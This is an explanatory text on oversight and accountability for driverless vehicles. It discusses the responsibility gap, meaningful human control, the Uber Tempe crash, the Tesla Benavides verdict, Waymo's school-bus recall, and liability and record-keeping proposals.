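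A safety result is hard to prove, however. About 1.2 people die on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death before its engineers could be 95% confident that its death rate was below that average (3 ÷ 1.2 × 100 million). Careful drivers have fewer fatal crashes than average, so showing that a fleet matches them would take more miles. Regulators therefore have to rely partly on simulations, track tests, audits and data on less serious crashes, which happen often enough to measure.

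The Austin school-bus case shows what each kind of rule can miss. The remote agent was available, had live video and could have told the taxi to wait, so a rule requiring such a person would not have prevented the mistake. A rule based on results could have revealed that the taxis kept passing school buses, but only after some had done so. None of the rules in the table requires a second check of an agent's answer, which might have caught the error in time.

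### Where a machine may supervise

British law goes furthest in accepting a machine as the real-time supervisor. Under the 2024 Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, so a taxi that needed such monitoring would fail the legal test for self-driving. The UN rules also accept a machine in this role for features without a fallback user.

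Laws and standards also assign some safety decisions to machines in narrower settings. The international standard for driverless industrial trucks, ISO 3691-4, requires the truck to detect people in its path and stop. Pilots must follow the collision-avoidance system even when an air traffic controller instructs otherwise.

Rules more often require a person where stopping is impossible or would not end the danger, as with an airliner in flight. Aviation regulators also compare any new arrangement with two-pilot flights, which already have very few fatal accidents. Even on roads, people still do the slower jobs, such as approving an unusual manoeuvre, talking to the police or suspending the service.

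The US weapons directive doesn't require the usual senior approval for certain weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against incoming missiles, because an attack may arrive faster than people can choose targets. An operator must still be able to stop these weapons. The directive also requires an autonomous weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing.

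## Who answers for harm when nobody was driving?

Oversight rules apply before an accident. When a machine hurts someone anyway, people ask who should be accountable, and they may mean any of four things:

- *Blame* means criticising or punishing someone for doing wrong. It is fair only if that person could have known better and acted differently.
- *Compensation* means paying the injured people or their families.
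- The *duty to explain* means giving a truthful account of what happened, with records to support it.
- The *duty to fix* means changing the machine, or the way people run it, so that the harm does not recur.

A company can owe compensation, information and repairs even when no individual deserves blame. Suppose a warehouse robot crushes a worker's foot because a brake part had a hidden crack that no reasonable inspection would have found. Nobody did anything wrong, but the company's insurer can still pay the worker, the company can hand over the robot's logs, and the manufacturer can replace the same part in every other robot.

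Different institutions enforce these duties. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) lists courts, professional bodies, parliaments, auditors and the public. A criminal court mainly punishes, while a road-safety regulator can demand a recall but doesn't pay victims. A company may therefore settle quickly with a family without explaining what went wrong or fixing it.

### The responsibility gap

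In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*, meaning harm for which no person seems fairly to blame. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it.
2. A machine that learns can acquire behaviour that neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control.
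3. The machine cannot bear responsibility itself.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines cause.

Matthias did not expect society to give these machines up, so he thought it would have to face the gap.

Critics reply that people can be responsible for a risk without foreseeing the particular accident. A quarry manager who blasts rock beside a road cannot predict where each stone will land, but he chose to blast there. The developers of a driverless taxi likewise know that its software will sometimes misread a scene, and they decide how much to test it, where to run it and what should happen when it fails. If they accept an unreasonable risk, they deserve blame for that decision.

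This reply only partly closes the gap. A careful company may take a reasonable risk and still hurt someone, and blame is then as misplaced as it was for the cracked brake. Hundreds of engineers may also each make a defensible choice, but the choices may be dangerous in combination. In that case, it makes more sense to blame the company, or the managers whose job was to look at the whole system, than any one engineer.

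The gap also concerns only blame. Many legal systems already make manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products without proof that anyone was careless, so an injured person can be compensated even while philosophers disagree about the first premise.

### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that designers prevent the gap. They set two conditions for *meaningful human control*, a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons.

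The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. A taxi tracks the reason for the school-bus rule if it waits for as long as children may be crossing, but not if it stops for the bus and then drives on because it is holding up traffic.

The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

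Neither condition requires a person to watch the machine or press a button. An airbag can satisfy both, although no human is in the loop when it inflates. A person who approves every action may still have no meaningful control because, as Methnani and colleagues point out, they may have no influence over the parts of the system that matter.

The conditions are hard to turn into a test. A passenger who is late for a flight and a pedestrian at the kerb have different reasons, and somebody has to decide whose reasons the car should follow. A company could also satisfy the tracing condition on paper by naming a responsible engineer who has no power to delay a software release.

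That engineer might become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the company and the reputation of its technology. Elish's examples include the pilots of Air France 447, whose mistakes received more public attention than the automation that had left them unprepared.

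Matthias worried that nobody would take the blame, while Elish worried that the nearest person would take too much of it. A fatal crash in Arizona is a test case for both ideas.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe at 9:58 p.m., away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, employed by Uber to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

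| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Detected her, but not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Assumed she was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and unknown object | Predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Made the same two predictions in turn |
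| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency and held back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

The car was travelling at about 72 km/h and first detected her from nearly 110 metres away, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using its record of her earlier movement, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road.

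Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car gave Vasquez no warning during that second. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking no longer could, so the car barely slowed and hit Herzberg at 63 km/h. Braking at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared from the start of the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to about 30 km/h, ignoring the time brakes take to engage. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving.

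A camera inside the car recorded Vasquez looking down for long periods throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB found from her phone records that she was streaming a television programme. Her lawyers said the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging app on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

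The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. Uber could review video of its drivers but rarely did. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the staff in each test car from two people to one (Fortune, 2019). The NTSB also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by drugs.

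Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. Prosecutors declined to charge the company. In September 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. A prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that a crash had been inevitable once Uber put her in the car alone.

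The crash left no responsibility gap, because although nobody predicted it, people at Uber had chosen the braking delay, disabled the Volvo's safeguard and removed the second employee. The software failed Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition because it responded to changing labels for an object instead of to the object's movement into the car's path. Investigators could still trace the design to the company that chose it.

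Vasquez fits Elish's description only partly. She could have braked at any time, and Uber had told her to keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake pedal. But her control depended on staying attentive for hours, which experiments suggest few people can do. The case resembles a moral crumple zone mainly because the prosecution punished her lapse but not the company's decisions.

Uber did more to explain and fix the failure. It gave investigators the car's data, which the table above relies on. It changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its label changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe. It also put the second employee back in the car and began monitoring drivers' attention during tests. Fortune reports that Uber told the NTSB the new software would have begun to brake more than four seconds before impact. Uber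 had already studied that crash, though, and it is harder to design software for crashes that haven't happened yet.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Unlike a criminal prosecution of one person, a civil jury can divide fault. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a level 2 system, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 100 km/h and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, who was standing nearby, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

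Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. Lawyers for Angulo and Benavides's family replied that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that its marketing encouraged them to trust the software too much.

On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled separately. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

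The award separates two of the four kinds of accountability. The $43 million is compensation, based on the victims' losses and Tesla's share of the fault. The $200 million is punitive damages, a form of blame meant to punish the defendant and deter others. The jury could blame the company heavily without excusing the driver, whereas the Tempe prosecution charged only the driver.

Another jury could have assigned different percentages, however. The verdict also concerns a car that a person was supposed to supervise, whereas a driverless taxi has no driver to take the two-thirds of the responsibility that McGee bore.

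### Repairing a whole fleet

A court can fine a human driver who passes a stopped school bus, but that doesn't change other drivers' habits. If a driverless taxi passes one, every taxi in the fleet may have the same fault, and one software update can correct them all.

Waymo describes such a fault in the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US road-safety agency, NHTSA. Its cars are designed to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out, even though stopping for a school bus is more important than keeping out of the way.

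| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A car passes a bus in the first incident that Waymo later attributes to the fault |
| 30 October | Waymo's field safety committee decides to release a correction outside the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 2 December | Its safety board decides to conduct a formal recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |
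| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the correction worked |

Waymo updated the fleet in less than two weeks, far less time than any company would need to retrain 3,000 human drivers. It reported 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

But incidents continued. CBT News reports that Austin's school district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, including one on 1 December, after Waymo had finished the update. Waymo nevertheless declined Texas authorities' request to suspend its service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

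NHTSA's query into Waymo covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). When it opened the query, NHTSA wrote that most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

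Neither statement shows whether the correction worked. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, and much more time has passed since the update, so most incidents could have happened after it even if they became rarer per school day. The absence of citations is also limited evidence, because schools close for the summer and a citation requires somebody to record the violation. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* attributes the large number of reports from Austin mainly to the enforcement cameras on its buses. Regulators would need the number of violations per thousand encounters with a stopped school bus, before and after the update.

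The update may also have corrected only one of several causes. Changing how a car predicts traffic would not correct a mistake like the one the remote agent made in Austin on 12 January 2026. The duty to fix therefore extends to the remote staff, the questions they receive and their training.

Koopman argues that a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence. He proposes a points system for driverless cars, under which repeated offences would force a company to stop operating, either entirely or in the conditions where the offences occur, such as on streets near schools at the start and end of the day. He roughly estimates that Waymo's record around school buses was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. That estimate is uncertain, but the proposal doesn't depend on it. The points system would press the company to find a fix that works, and would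 protect children in the meantime.

### Three ways to assign responsibility

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act transfers responsibility from the user to a company. The English and Scottish Law Commissions, which designed the scheme, considered levels of automation legally meaningless, according to *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022). They wanted the law to treat a vehicle as either self-driving or not. While an authorised vehicle drives itself, its user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way it drives. The company behind it faces fines or the loss of its authorisation, and managers can face prosecution if the company hides or falsifies safety information. An earlier act, from 2018, makes the insurer pay victims first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

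The transfer doesn't cover test cars that need an attentive safety driver, so the driver in the Tempe crash could still face prosecution if it happened in Britain.

Koopman and the law professor William Widen propose that the law should treat the software as a "computer driver" with the same duty of care as a human driver, and make its manufacturer answer for any breach. The court would ask whether a careful human driver would have avoided the crash. It would not need to find the faulty line of code, which could require expert work costing more than a minor injury claim is worth. In Tempe, the victim's family would only have had to show that a competent driver would have braked for someone crossing a lit road. For cars that hand control back to a person, Koopman and Widen would allow at least ten seconds before that person could be at fault, so a manufacturer could not shift the blame with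 a last-moment alert.

This standard helps less when a machine does something no human driver does. There is no obvious human standard for how quickly dispatch software should withdraw 800 cars from a blackout. Holding a car to a human standard might also excuse a crash that better software would easily have prevented.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and makes the manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defect, without proof of carelessness. A defect can come from a later update or from the lack of a necessary security update. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and may presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant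 shows that the defect or link is likely.

Suppose a driverless taxi hits a cyclist because its latest update misjudges bicycles with trailers.

| | UK scheme | Koopman and Widen | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the cyclist | The insurer, which can then recover the money from the company | The manufacturer of the computer driver | The manufacturer |
| What the cyclist must show | The car caused the accident while driving itself | A careful human driver would have avoided the crash | The software was defective and caused the injury, unless a presumption applies |
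| Who else can act | The regulator can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation | Regulators, under separate laws | Regulators, under separate laws |

The British scheme would probably pay the cyclist fastest. Koopman and Widen's standard would suit countries where injured people have to sue. The European directive also covers robots and medical devices. None of the three guarantees a repair, so each needs a regulator with power over the fleet.

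### Reconstructing who decided

All these schemes depend on knowing what happened. Ordinary crash recorders store a few seconds of speed, braking and steering data, which show how a car moved but not why. If a taxi drives past a stopped school bus, investigators need to determine which of several possible decision-makers made that choice.

| Possible decision-maker | Records that would reveal its part |
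|---|---|
| The car's main software | Sensor data, how the software classified each object, and its plan before any advice arrived |
| A safety monitor | The main controller's command, the command that reached the motors and brakes, and the reason for any difference |
| A remote adviser | The question, the video as it appeared on the adviser's screen, the answer, and whether the car accepted, changed or rejected it |
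| Fleet-management software | Each route, speed limit or order to resume, with the rule or forecast behind it |
| Managers | Known faults, software approvals, staffing levels and reasons for staying in service |

Whether the adviser caused the mistake depends on what the car planned to do before it received the advice. If the car was going to drive on anyway, the adviser failed to stop the mistake but did not cause it. If the car was going to stay where it was, the adviser's wrong answer caused it to drive on.

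The records also need matching clocks. Suppose an adviser's "no" reaches a taxi at 7:55:10.0 and the taxi starts to move at 7:55:10.3. If investigators take the time of the answer from a control centre clock that runs half a second fast, the taxi will appear to have moved first. Investigators also need to know how old the video was when the adviser saw it, because the adviser may have answered correctly about a scene that had already changed.

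*Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* proposes giving every person and program in the system a single superior and an "authorised power", the range of actions it may take without asking that superior. Investigators could then check whether the dispatch software exceeded its limits. If it did, they would look to its developers, and if it didn't, to whoever set the limits. This is a design proposal, and the limits would be harder to define for software that learns, but it would link a machine's decision to an identifiable person or role.

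The company that may be at fault usually holds all these records. In the Benavides case, Tesla said for years that it could not find detailed data from the crash. An expert hired by the victims' lawyers then recovered evidence from the car's computer that the car had sent the data to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Tesla acknowledged having the data but denied deliberately hiding it. A regulator faced the same problem when Cruise gave it an incomplete account of its 2023 crash. Companies still withhold how often their remote staff intervene.

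Regulators can demand some of this information. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) told Waymo that the agency would look for incidents similar to the one that prompted its school-bus investigation, and CBT News reports that the company's answers were due on 20 January 2026. A victim's lawyer has less power and may learn what to ask for only after the company has deleted it. A law could require companies to preserve the full record of every serious incident automatically, send a sealed copy to an independent body, and release it to investigators and injured people under rules that protect passengers' privacy.
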